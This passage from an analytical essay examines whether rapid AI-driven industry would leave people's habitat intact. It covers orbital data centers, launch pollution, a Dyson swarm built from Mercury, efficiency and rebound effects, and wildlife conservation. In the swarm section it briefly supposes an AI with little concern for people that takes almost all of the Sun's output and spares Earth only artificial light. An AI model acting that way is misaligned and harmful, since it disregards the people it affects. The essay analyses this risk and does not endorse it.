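| In orbit, at $50 per kilogram, with much lighter servers | $30.3 billion |

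Chips and other computing hardware cost $25.6 billion in every row, so even the best case in orbit costs only 18% less than the cheaper option on Earth. Nobody could replace failed chips in orbit, and a data center there might lose 38% of its computing power in five years. The figures already include this loss. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest models. The lower launch prices depend on SpaceX making its Starship rocket fully reusable. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but finds it credible that orbit could take most new capacity during the 2030s.

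*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the heat output of one satellite at 100 kilowatts. At that rate, a million satellites would use 100 gigawatts, or about 880 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the IEA projects all data centers will use in 2030. They would reduce the need for power plants and cooling water on Earth only if companies launched them instead of building data centers on the ground. Mines and chip factories would stay on Earth either way.

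### Pollution from launches and re-entry

Launching a data center into orbit would emit less carbon dioxide than running it on gas power on Earth. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that launching a 10 kg, 2-kilowatt computer on a reusable Starship would emit about 330 kg of CO₂, while running it on gas would emit roughly 8,000 kg every year. Forethought assumes much heavier equipment, requiring about 270 launches per gigawatt, but those launches would still emit about a thirtieth as much CO₂ as five years of gas power. Solar power on Earth would avoid most of the emissions from both launches and gas.

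Rockets do more harm through what they release high in the atmosphere, where no rain washes it out. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a model, average ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.17% with 884 launches a year and by 0.29% with 2,040, though the smaller loss could be chance variation in the model. The ozone layer is still about 2% thinner than before industrial chemicals damaged it, and it has been recovering by about 0.3% a decade, so the larger loss would cancel roughly ten years of recovery. Chlorine from solid-fuel rockets caused much of the loss, and soot caused most of the rest by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around the ozone.

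Proposals for orbital computing would require many more launches than either case. The table is based on an assumed 150 tonnes per launch and five-year life for each satellite.

| Case | Launches per year | Multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All launches in 2025 | 329 | 1 |
| Revell and colleagues' larger case | 2,040 | 6 |
| Replacing a million 100-kilowatt satellites | 5,500 | 17 |
| Forethought's fast scenario | More than 10,000 | More than 30 |
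| Elon Musk's goal of 1 to 10 million tonnes a year | 6,700 to 67,000 | 20 to 200 |

The 2025 count comes from Physics World's *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere*. If ozone loss rose in proportion to launches, 10,000 a year would cause a loss of about 1.4%. That probably overstates the loss from chlorine, because Starship burns methane, which produces none. Its soot is harder to predict. Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene used by the Falcon 9, SpaceX's current main rocket, but a Starship carries about nine times as much propellant. *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions* (Barker, Marais and colleagues, 2026) projects a much smaller effect from the rockets now in use. TUN's *Satellite Megaconstellations Are Polluting the Upper Atmosphere* reports its projection as a 0.02% ozone loss from all launches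 by 2029.

Satellites add metal to the atmosphere when they burn up. About 10% of the particles in the stratosphere already contain elements from spacecraft, according to *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions*. Fabbretti (2026) reports in *SpaceX quemó 260 satélites Starlink en la atmósfera en seis meses* that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide, and that the constellations planned before the data centers could release more than 360 tonnes a year. By Forethought's ratio of weight to power, a million 100-kilowatt satellites would weigh about 4 million tonnes. If a fifth burned up each year and left the same proportion of oxide, they would release about 100,000 tonnes annually.

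Nobody has published a simulation of that exact case, but researchers have simulated a smaller and a larger one. At 10,000 tonnes of re-entering material a year, US government scientists found that the particles changed temperatures and winds enough to slightly weaken the Antarctic ozone hole. At 5 million tonnes of aluminum oxide a year, a geoengineering study cited by Revell and colleagues found a 10% ozone loss. Scaling the second result linearly gives a loss of 0.2% for Starmind and 2.4% for the top of Musk's range. These figures are very rough, because burned satellites leave finer particles at greater heights, and *The world banned CFCs and put the ozone layer on a path* (Brown, 2026) notes that models disagree sharply about the size of the effect.

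An ozone loss of 2% would cause more skin cancer but would not make Earth uninhabitable. It would still do harm on a planetary scale, and the ozone layer is one of only two systems now within their planetary boundaries. The scientists interviewed in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (Pultarova, 2026) also worry about thresholds that nobody has identified. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

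Debris could keep industry from leaving Earth. More than a million fragments between 1 and 10 cm wide already circle in low orbit, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). If collisions made fragments faster than air resistance removed them, the chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, could close some orbits for decades. Forethought considers the risk manageable, since Starlink satellites have had no confirmed failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. But that record is little evidence of how safe a million satellites would be, since there would be about 50 times as many satellites as orbit Earth today and about 2,500 times as many pairs that could collide.

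### Taking Mercury apart

Rockets from Earth could not carry a very large industry into space cleanly. Moving enough computing off Earth to avoid waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would take about 330 million Starship launches at Forethought's ratio. If the rockets' methane came from natural gas, those launches would emit about 870 billion tonnes of CO₂, as much as people now emit in two decades. An industry of that size would have to build mostly from material already in space.

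The largest version of this is a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed building data centers in such a swarm, Grist reports. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how fast machines could build a swarm out of material from Mercury. The calculation assumes full automation and starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that launch material into space, where factories turn half of it into more collectors. The collectors send a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury, and a tenth of that energy goes into lifting more material.

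Each batch takes five years to process and place, so progress is slow at first. But a square kilometer of collectors can lift enough material in five years to build nearly 700 more. Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong guesses that the world could build the first square kilometer in about 15 years if everyone wanted to.

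People on Earth would get little warning from dimming sunlight. If the swarm doubled every year near the end, it would block 1% of the Sun's light about six and a half years before completion, 10% about three years before, and half one year before. By its fifteenth year, it would collect more power than humanity uses now while blocking less than a hundred-millionth of the light. Astronomers could detect the mining much earlier, but people might no longer be able to stop it.

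The 31-year schedule is weakest on heat, the subject of *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique by the blogger thequantummilkman. Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8×10³⁰ joules. If only a tenth of the energy used goes into separation and the rest heats the planet over four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate that heat away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even if the heat equaled only 1% of the separation energy, the surface would reach 2,400 K, hot enough to melt iron. With that little heat, keeping the surface at 1,000 K would still stretch the work to about 135 years.

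This makes the schedule for dismantling all of Mercury doubtful, but Earth could still lose sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors average 3.9 kg per square meter, and films with a hundredth of that mass per square meter would need only about 1% of the planet. With the same 1% heat loss, machines could lift that much material in about two years without exceeding 1,000 K.

### What sparing Earth's sunlight would cost

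Earth receives 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the fraction behind Yudkowsky's comparison with $77. A gap that small would be enough only if the Sun were a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of its disk reaches Earth from slightly different directions, so a gap near the Sun has to be much wider than Earth.

If r is the swarm's distance from the Sun and D is Earth's, the gap needs a radius of

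ρ = R☉(1 − r/D) + R⊕(r/D),

where R☉ and R⊕ are the radii of the Sun and Earth. At Mercury's average distance, r/D is 0.387 and ρ is about 429,000 km. The gap takes up (ρ/2r)² of the sphere, or 1.4×10⁻⁵. This is about 30,000 times the point-source figure.

| Arrangement | Share of the Sun's output given up | Same share of a $170 billion fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
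| One layer at Mercury's distance, with a gap that follows Earth | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| The same, with more collectors 1.5 million km from Earth | 2×10⁻⁹ | $340 |
| One layer with a fixed gap all along Earth's orbit | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

A swarm could not leave the gap empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Each collector would have to turn edge-on to the Sun for the five hours or so it took to pass in front of Earth. A second layer near Earth could catch most of the light that went through the gap and missed the planet. The light would be weaker there, so a square meter of collector would gather only about 4% as much energy as one at Mercury's distance.

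Builders could also close the swarm and light Earth with lamps. If the collectors were one-third efficient and the lamps one-half, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 3×10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Growing food for 8 billion people indoors would take far less, about 2×10⁻¹³ before losses in the collectors. Sparing people would thus take anywhere from less than a trillionth to almost 1% of the Sun's output, depending on the design and on how much of Earth the builders keep alive. An AI with only a slight concern for people might power lamps but not leave a permanent gap in a single-layer swarm.

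### Would Earth freeze?

Unless the machines in a closed swarm stored energy, they would have to radiate as much power as they receive from the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the outside of the swarm would settle at about 630 K (360°C). If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power as it does now, nearly all of it as infrared. The usual claim that a closed swarm would freeze Earth leaves out this heat.

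Earth reflects 30% of sunlight but would absorb most of this infrared. If Earth absorbed all of it, a simple heat balance puts the average temperature at about 5°C, compared with 15°C at the surface today. The real figure could be lower, because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground. The oceans might stay liquid in many places. But less than a ten-billionth of the radiation would be visible light, so photosynthesis would stop, and people would run out of food unless they could grow it under lamps.

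Leaving a gap for sunlight creates the opposite problem.

| Swarm | Sunlight on Earth | Total power reaching Earth | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, radiating evenly | None | About the same as today | Dark, perhaps not frozen |
| Closed, sending its heat away from Earth | None | Almost none | Land freezes within weeks |
| With a gap, radiating evenly | Normal | About double | Far too hot for people |
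| With a gap and an infrared shield | Normal | About the same as today | Livable |

In the third case, leaving only the gap would make Earth uninhabitable. Earth would absorb up to 580 watts per square meter instead of 240, which would warm it by more than 60°C even without climate feedbacks. Builders who wanted to keep Earth habitable could place an infrared-reflecting film between Earth and the swarm, with a hole for sunlight. At 1.5 million km from Earth, the film would need only about 1/34,000 of the swarm's area.

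### Would industry leave Earth before filling it?

Building in space would relieve Earth only if growth moved there soon enough, and industry on Earth has a large head start. A million satellites using 100 GW would use 0.5% as much energy as humanity does today. If energy use on Earth and in space doubled equally fast from those levels, Earth's would always be 200 times as large. Even if energy use in space doubled twice as often, it would not catch up until Earth's had doubled 7.6 times. Waste heat on Earth would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight after only six doublings. For space to relieve Earth, investors would have to stop expanding on Earth well before the space economy became the larger one.

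Launch prices below $100 per kilogram would be an early sign that computing could move to orbit. A stronger sign would be data centers on the ground using less energy as orbital capacity grew, because this would show that satellites were replacing them. For heavier industry, the most informative measure would be how many tonnes of equipment space factories could build for each tonne that arrived from Earth. While that figure is close to one, growth in space still depends on mines and factories on Earth. If it reached hundreds, with chips and replacement machines included, space industry could grow with little further demand on the planet.

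Success in space would not by itself make companies stop building on Earth. A company that could profit in both places would have reason to expand in both until land, energy or regulation made the next site on Earth more expensive than one in orbit.

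## Does greater efficiency shrink the footprint?

Industry that stays on Earth could still spare people's habitat if it used less land, energy and material for everything it made. Its footprint, or total use of a resource, is

footprint = output × resource use per unit of output.

The footprint shrinks only if intensity, the resources used per unit of output, falls faster than output grows. The 1997 book *Factor Four*, quoted in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024), said people could "live twice as well — yet use half as much". That means twice the output at a quarter of the intensity. If output grew eightfold instead, the same efficiency gain would double the footprint.

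Resource use can grow more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling) or fall while the economy grows (absolute decoupling). Only absolute decoupling reduces pressure on the human habitat.

The result can also depend on whose resource use one counts. A territorial account covers the resources that factories, vehicles and homes use inside a country's borders. A consumption-based account covers the resources used worldwide to make what the country's residents buy. If a country closes its steelworks and imports the steel, its territorial footprint shrinks, but its consumption-based footprint may not.

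### The record so far

*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use, and greenhouse gas emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer et al., 2020) is the broadest survey of the evidence. It covers 835 peer-reviewed works that measured past decoupling, selected from 11,609 references in a search that ran to June 2019. It found that relative decoupling was common and long-term absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrialized countries had recently cut CO₂ emissions while their economies grew, though the cuts were smaller in consumption-based accounts.

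Haberl and colleagues report that world GDP grew by 3.5% a year from 1960 to 2014 and CO₂ emissions by 2.5%. Over those 54 years, the economy grew more than sixfold and emissions nearly fourfold. From 2000 to 2014, both grew by 2.8% a year, so there was no decoupling. Material use also kept pace with GDP after 2000. Countries generally reduced their total material use only during recessions or very slow growth.

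For energy, the review found that economies had learned to get more work from each tonne of fuel but still needed about as much work for each dollar of output. They had partly decoupled from the fuel they burned, but not from useful exergy, the work they got out of it. Exergy measures how much work a quantity of energy can do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has an exergy of one kilowatt-hour, but the same amount of heat at 80°C, in surroundings at 20°C, has only 0.17. Gains in work per tonne of fuel must eventually slow down, because no engine or furnace can be more than 100% efficient.

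Newer figures are similar for energy and materials and somewhat better for carbon. In 2025 the Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific assessment, counted 35 countries that had cut fossil CO₂ emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as a decade earlier. World emissions still reached a record. The IEA found that energy demand rose by 2.2% in 2024 while the world economy grew by about 3.2%. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that material extraction rose from about 31 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024. The world economy grew faster over the same period, roughly fivefold, so this is relative decoupling. Without new policies, the programme expects extraction to be 60% higher in 2060 than in 2020.

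### The optimists and the skeptics

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, argues in *More from Less* (2019) that rich economies have begun to use less material in total. By 2015, American steel use was more than 15% below its peak in 2000, aluminum use was 32% below its peak and copper use 40%, though the economy kept growing. Materials cost money, so companies look for ways to use less of them. The first aluminum drink cans weighed about 85 grams, and modern ones weigh about 13. McAfee does not expect markets to deal with pollution, because polluters don't have to pay for it, and says that governments must.

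Jesse Ausubel of Rockefeller University makes a similar case for land. His group studied 100 commodities in the United States and found that absolute use had peaked for 36, while use relative to the size of the economy had peaked for 53 more. In 2012 Ausubel and two colleagues predicted that the world was at "peak farmland", because yields were rising faster than demand for crops. They expected farmland to shrink by about 146 million hectares by 2060, two and a half times the size of France.

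Advanced AI could strengthen this argument. If engineering work became almost free, companies could redesign every product to use less material, including products that are not worth an engineer's time today. Cheap robot labor would also make land and metal a larger share of what things cost, giving companies more reason to use less of both.

Skeptics reply that the American figures leave out much of the metal in imported goods. In 2015 Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues calculated consumption-based material footprints for 186 countries and found that rich countries had decoupled economic growth from material use much less than territorial accounts suggested, if at all. Satellite images also cast doubt on the farmland forecast, showing that cropland grew by 9% from 2003 to 2019, though pasture shrank.

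In 2023, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, two economists critical of growth, identified 11 rich countries that had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, even in consumption-based accounts of CO₂. But at the rates those countries had managed, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. This is a strong argument against relying on past rates, but it is weaker as a forecast because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then, and emissions could fall faster.

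Carbon emissions are also unusually easy to decouple from economic growth, since a country can replace coal with solar power and use just as much electricity. Land has no similar substitute, and replacing one metal usually means mining another. Success in cutting emissions is therefore poor evidence that an economy could grow without more mines and construction sites.

### The Jevons effect

Efficiency can also make output grow. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had made coal power cheaper, so industry found more uses for it and burned more coal. "As a rule, new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption", he wrote (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). The extra use is called the rebound effect, or the Jevons effect when it exceeds the saving. Economists disagree about how often that happens.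 *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) describes some who think it inevitable and others who deny it.

The effect of greater efficiency on energy use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency doubles and energy is the only cost, so the price halves. With a constant elasticity of ε, people buy 2^ε times as much. Each unit takes half the energy, so total energy use is multiplied by 2^ε/2, or 2^(ε−1).

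| Elasticity | Amount people buy | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls by 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises by 183% | Rises by 41% |

Demand for food is inelastic because people can eat only so much, so higher yields can spare farmland. Demand for computing has no such obvious limit, and an AI-run economy might have endless uses for it while needing little food.

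The effect also depends on where the saving comes from. Electricity costs AI companies much less than chips do. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computing, a better cooling system that halved the electricity used per unit of computing would lower the price by only 5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, people would buy 8% more computing, and total electricity use would fall by 46%. A chip that does twice as much work for the same price and power would halve the whole cost of computing, so with the same elasticity, total electricity use would rise by 41%.

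### Energy per AI query and in total

AI companies have made single queries much more efficient. Google's paper *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a similar figure for ChatGPT. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, also gives a similar figure. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

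| Use | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2024 | 7.91 |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 |
| Average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 |
| Median query in Microsoft's study | 0.31 |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, with model development | 0.6 |
| Prompt to a coding agent, mid-2026 | About 150 |

In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton warns that the companies' figures are hard to compare because they cover different tasks and different parts of the system.

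The last row comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own use of the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, because an agent plans, runs code, reads the results and tries again. About 96% of the text the model processed was earlier context that it reread at each step. The eight weeks of use took about 170 kilowatt-hours, though the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 330 because outsiders have to estimate the energy per word. Hausfather is a heavy user, so the average prompt to an agent probably uses less energy.

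A median can hide this change. If 99 queries in 100 use 0.31 watt-hours each and one uses 150, the median is still 0.31, but the average is nearly six times as high. In the Microsoft study, long reasoning queries more than doubled total energy use when they made up a tenth of requests.

Google's total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 and was about 3.5 times as high as in 2019, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). In 2024 the company's data centers did more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. Its electricity use still grew about 2.6-fold over those five years, so its computing must have grown roughly 15-fold. That is growth of about 73% a year, which outweighed the roughly 30% annual fall in electricity used per unit of computing.

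Google's emissions figures also depend heavily on what is counted. Axios reports that emissions from the company's electricity fell by 3% in 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* puts emissions from purchased energy at 2.8 million tonnes after allowing for clean-power contracts, but at 15.1 million tonnes based on the average mix of the grids Google draws from. The lower figure is a fair measure of Google's effect on the climate only if the contracts led to clean power plants that would not otherwise exist. Google's total emissions rose by 18%, mostly because its suppliers made more chips and servers.

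### Is this the Jevons effect?

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that AI is subject to the Jevons effect. It notes that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each new generation was more efficient. Hausfather makes the same argument over a longer period, noting that the best AI chips do about 150 times as many calculations per joule as in 2016, yet AI's energy use has risen.

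These figures show that total use rose despite efficiency gains, but not that the gains caused the rise. AI models also became much more useful. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, and many of those users would have come even if each query had used as much energy as before. The two causes are hard to separate because cheaper computing helped make better models possible.

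Efficiency has kept up with demand before. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet's point that alarming forecasts from the dot-com boom did not come true. Masanet, Koomey and others later estimated that data centers' workload grew by 550% from 2010 to 2018 while their electricity use grew by only 6%. During those years, many companies were moving from half-idle servers in their own offices to large, well-run data centers, a move they could make only once. Oviedo and colleagues hope for similar gains and estimate that known improvements could cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. If AI's power demand kept doubling every year, as Ostrovsky reports it has in recent years, even a 20-fold saving would cancel only a little over four years of growth.

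Saving energy in training would reduce AI's footprint less than it might seem. Some Google researchers predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) responds that companies can reuse a trained model in search engines, office software and phones, so total energy use can grow even if training does not. The United Nations University study summarized by UN India attributes 80% to 90% of AI's energy demand to everyday use.

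AI could also save resources in other industries. Vahdat and colleagues estimate that five Google products, including fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, helped others avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, more than twice what Google emitted. But such estimates compare emissions with what they would have been without the products, and drivers who save fuel may drive more or spend the money on a flight. The 2026 review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* found that research on AI's system-wide effects was scarce and mostly theoretical, and that only 31% of it dealt with rebound effects like these.

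### When output doubles every year

Rapid growth makes absolute decoupling much harder even if there is no rebound.

| Output doubles every | Yearly fall in intensity that keeps the footprint constant |
|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth a year) | 2.9% |
| 10 years | 6.7% |
| 2 years | 29% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

The world economy's CO₂ intensity fell by about 1% a year from 1960 to 2014, too slowly to offset even ordinary growth. Google's computing improved by about 30% a year, which would be just enough to offset a doubling of output every two years. No heavy industry has sustained a rate of improvement close to that.

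Past rates of efficiency improvement may be a poor guide, because an industrial explosion would also speed up learning. Suppose resource use per unit of output halved with every three doublings of output, as Forethought expects costs to do. After three doublings, output would be eight times as large and the footprint four times. After nine, output would be 512 times as large and the footprint 64 times. If all human energy use followed this pattern, it would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs after nine doublings of output, instead of the six it would take without efficiency gains. That would be a delay of three years if output doubled every year.

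### Physical floors

Some processes cannot get much more efficient. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and breaking those bonds takes about 7 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne of iron, whatever the method. Ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertilizer, contains about 19 GJ of chemical energy per tonne, so making it takes at least that much. The table gives rough figures for these two materials and for clinker, the main ingredient of cement.

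| Material | Minimum energy, GJ per tonne | Typical plant today, GJ per tonne | Doublings of output that a perfect process would offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 7 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Ammonia | 19 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Cement clinker | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

If steel output doubled every year, making steelworks perfectly efficient would delay the growth in their energy use by only about 20 months. Melting scrap takes far less energy than smelting ore, but little scrap would be available while industry was growing so fast.

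Computing has much more room to improve. Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses about 3.5×10⁻¹³ joules for one low-precision calculation. If each calculation erases about a thousand bits, the chip uses roughly 100,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for efficiency to double about 17 times. Ordinary silicon technology would probably reach its limit much sooner. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that it could become about 200 times as efficient as it was then, which is between seven and eight doublings. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one.

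Better software can also reduce the number of calculations a task takes, but nobody knows by how much. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) considers hardware that is 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these gains would offset about 13 doublings of demand, but the paper predicts that companies will put them toward longer reasoning and wider use.

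These floors apply to tonnes and calculations, not to economic value. GDP could rise without limit while steel output stayed the same, if growth came from lighter machines, better medicines or more enjoyable films. But the industrial explosion that Binder describes consists mainly of machinery, metals and construction, where production is closest to the floors. Absolute decoupling would be more plausible after the explosion, once factory owners had enough factories and turned to other things, but much of the damage could already have happened by then.

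### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data from AI companies would be their total electricity use, their total computing, and the average energy per task, including tasks done by agents. Few publish all of this. Hausfather notes that Anthropic has released no figures for energy per prompt or per word. Luccioni and colleagues add that the chipmaker TSMC gives no detailed data on its suppliers, so a chip's full footprint cannot be calculated.

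To measure rebound directly, researchers would need to know the price elasticity of demand, or how much more customers use a model when its price falls and its quality stays the same. AI companies cut prices often and could supply this information from their records. An elasticity well below 1 would mean that efficiency reduces energy use and that AI's growth has other causes. If it were well above 1, more efficient chips would raise energy use unless something else, such as a legal cap, limited it.

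For physical industry, the figure to watch is the energy, ore and land needed to make one robot, including what is used by the mines and power plants that supply it, wherever they are. Each time robot production doubles, that amount would have to fall by more than half for the footprint to shrink. Forethought's rate of learning implies a fall of about 21% per doubling. A fall of more than 50% for several doublings in a row would be strong evidence for the optimists' view that an AI-driven economy can grow while its footprint shrinks. A fall near 20% would mean efficiency was only slowing the footprint's growth.

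## What the protection of wildlife and of displaced people shows

If efficiency merely slows the growth of industry's footprint, people will keep their habitat only if someone decides to leave it alone. Humans have faced the same decision about other species and about people living where someone wanted a dam or a mine, with results ranging from full recovery to extinction.

### The state of wildlife

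Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked the causes of wildlife decline. They screened more than 45,000 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two causes, so that a cause would not rank high just because many researchers had studied it. Changes in land and sea use, mainly for crops and livestock, ranked first. Direct exploitation, such as fishing, hunting and logging, was a close second. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. On land, land use led by a statistically significant margin, so wildlife loss there is largely a side effect of how people use land.

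The Living Planet Index, the best-known measure, tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline at 73% between 1970 and 2022. This is the average change in population size, not the share of animals that have died or of species that are shrinking. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that half of the 35,803 populations declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable. The index multiplies changes instead of adding them, so steep declines weigh heavily. If one population falls by 90% and another grows by 50%, the average is √(0.1 × 1.5), or 0.39 of the starting size, a decline of 61%.

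The Living Planet Index probably overstates the loss of wildlife. In *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) give the example of a stable population of three animals surveyed in two separate periods. One pair of counts goes from three to five and the other from three to one. The errors are equal, but the index falls to √(5/3 × 1/3), or 0.75, even though the population hasn't changed. Many populations in the index have only two counts. Toszogyova and colleagues conclude that better measures are needed, not that wildlife is safe. WWF reports that species are disappearing at least 100 times faster than the natural rate.

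### Does conservation work?

*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Science*, is the broadest test. It covers 186 studies with 665 trials, each of which compared how some measure of biodiversity changed under protection with how it was expected to change without protection.

| Result of protection | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity improved, and did better than with no action | 45.4% |
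| Biodiversity declined, but more slowly than with no action | 20.6% |
| Biodiversity improved, but less than with no action | 11.6% |
| Biodiversity declined, and did worse than with no action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |

Protection helped in two-thirds of the trials. The largest average effect came from removing invasive species, such as rats on an island, which seldom costs an industry anything. Parks and reserves, which do keep farmers and loggers out, had a much smaller but still clear effect. Other measures against habitat loss did better than reserves, but few studies covered them. Some failures came from weak enforcement and others from mistakes, as when workers in India pulled out invasive algae and spread it to new places.

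These results come from places where someone had already paid for protection and for measuring it. Half of the studies came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and the median trial lasted less than five years. Very few tested pollution control or adaptation to climate change, which are the measures closest to what people would need to protect them from planetary harm.

Langhammer and colleagues estimate that the world spends more than $121 billion a year on conservation, or about 0.1% of world output. Christiano thinks an AI might have to give up a billionth of its resources to spare people. The share spent on conservation is a million times as large, yet it has not stopped the decline of wildlife, because farmland and timber are worth far more than 0.1% of output.

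### Five species

**Whales.** Whalers killed about 3 million great whales in less than 200 years for products that included lamp oil, soap and margarine, according to WWF's *Forty years after the commercial whaling ban*. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whaling continued. Steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch faster species, and chemists learned to harden the oil into margarine. The killing peaked a century later, at about 700,000 whales in the 1960s, according to EIA, a group that campaigns against whaling.

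In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments set catch limits, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from 1986. Several species already had protection by then, although the moratorium gets much of the credit for the recovery of whales. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* dates this protection to 1935 for right whales and the mid-1960s for humpback and blue whales. Early rules were easy to break. Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 unreported whales, and most of the cheating ended only after international observers joined the ships in 1972. By 1986 industry had cheaper oils, and few large whales remained to catch.

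Humpbacks off Brazil had fallen below 4% of their original number by the mid-1950s, according to *Whale, Whale, Everywhere*, but have since regained most of it. Other whales are still rare. IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition* puts Antarctic blue whales at just over 2,000, down from 250,000 before whaling. *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales* estimates that the species is at about 9% of its former number in the southwestern Atlantic, more than 80 years after governments protected it.

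A hunting ban also cannot protect whales from a changing ocean. The North Pacific humpback population doubled to about 33,000 between 2002 and 2012, then fell by a fifth by 2021. *Bellwethers of change* attributes the fall to a loss of prey and links it to a severe marine heatwave.

**Mountain gorillas.** Poaching and habitat loss had left about 250 gorillas in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa by 1981. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared two sets of gorillas there from 1967 to 2008. Gorillas accustomed to people, which came to have all-day guards and veterinary care, increased by 4.1% a year. Those with only ordinary patrols decreased by 0.7% a year, although even these patrols were unusually strong, with more than one field worker for every two gorillas. Tourism helped pay for the protection, bringing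 Rwanda's park service about $8 million in 2008.

Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that the last complete counts found a total of 1,063 mountain gorillas in the Virungas and Uganda's Bwindi forest, and that early results from a new census point to further growth. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that the Bwindi forest is not growing along with the gorilla population.

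**Bald eagles.** The insecticide DDT built up in fish, and eagles that ate the fish laid eggs with shells too thin to survive. Farmers did not spray DDT to harm eagles, so this case is especially close to side-effect displacement. A 1940 law against killing eagles could not help, because spraying a field did not break it. By 1963 only 417 nesting pairs remained in the United States outside Alaska. When the government banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972, farmers had already cut their use by about 85% from its 1959 peak, partly because insects had become resistant and other insecticides were available, some of which were more dangerous to farmworkers. In 2021 the US Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that there were about 71,000 nesting pairs.

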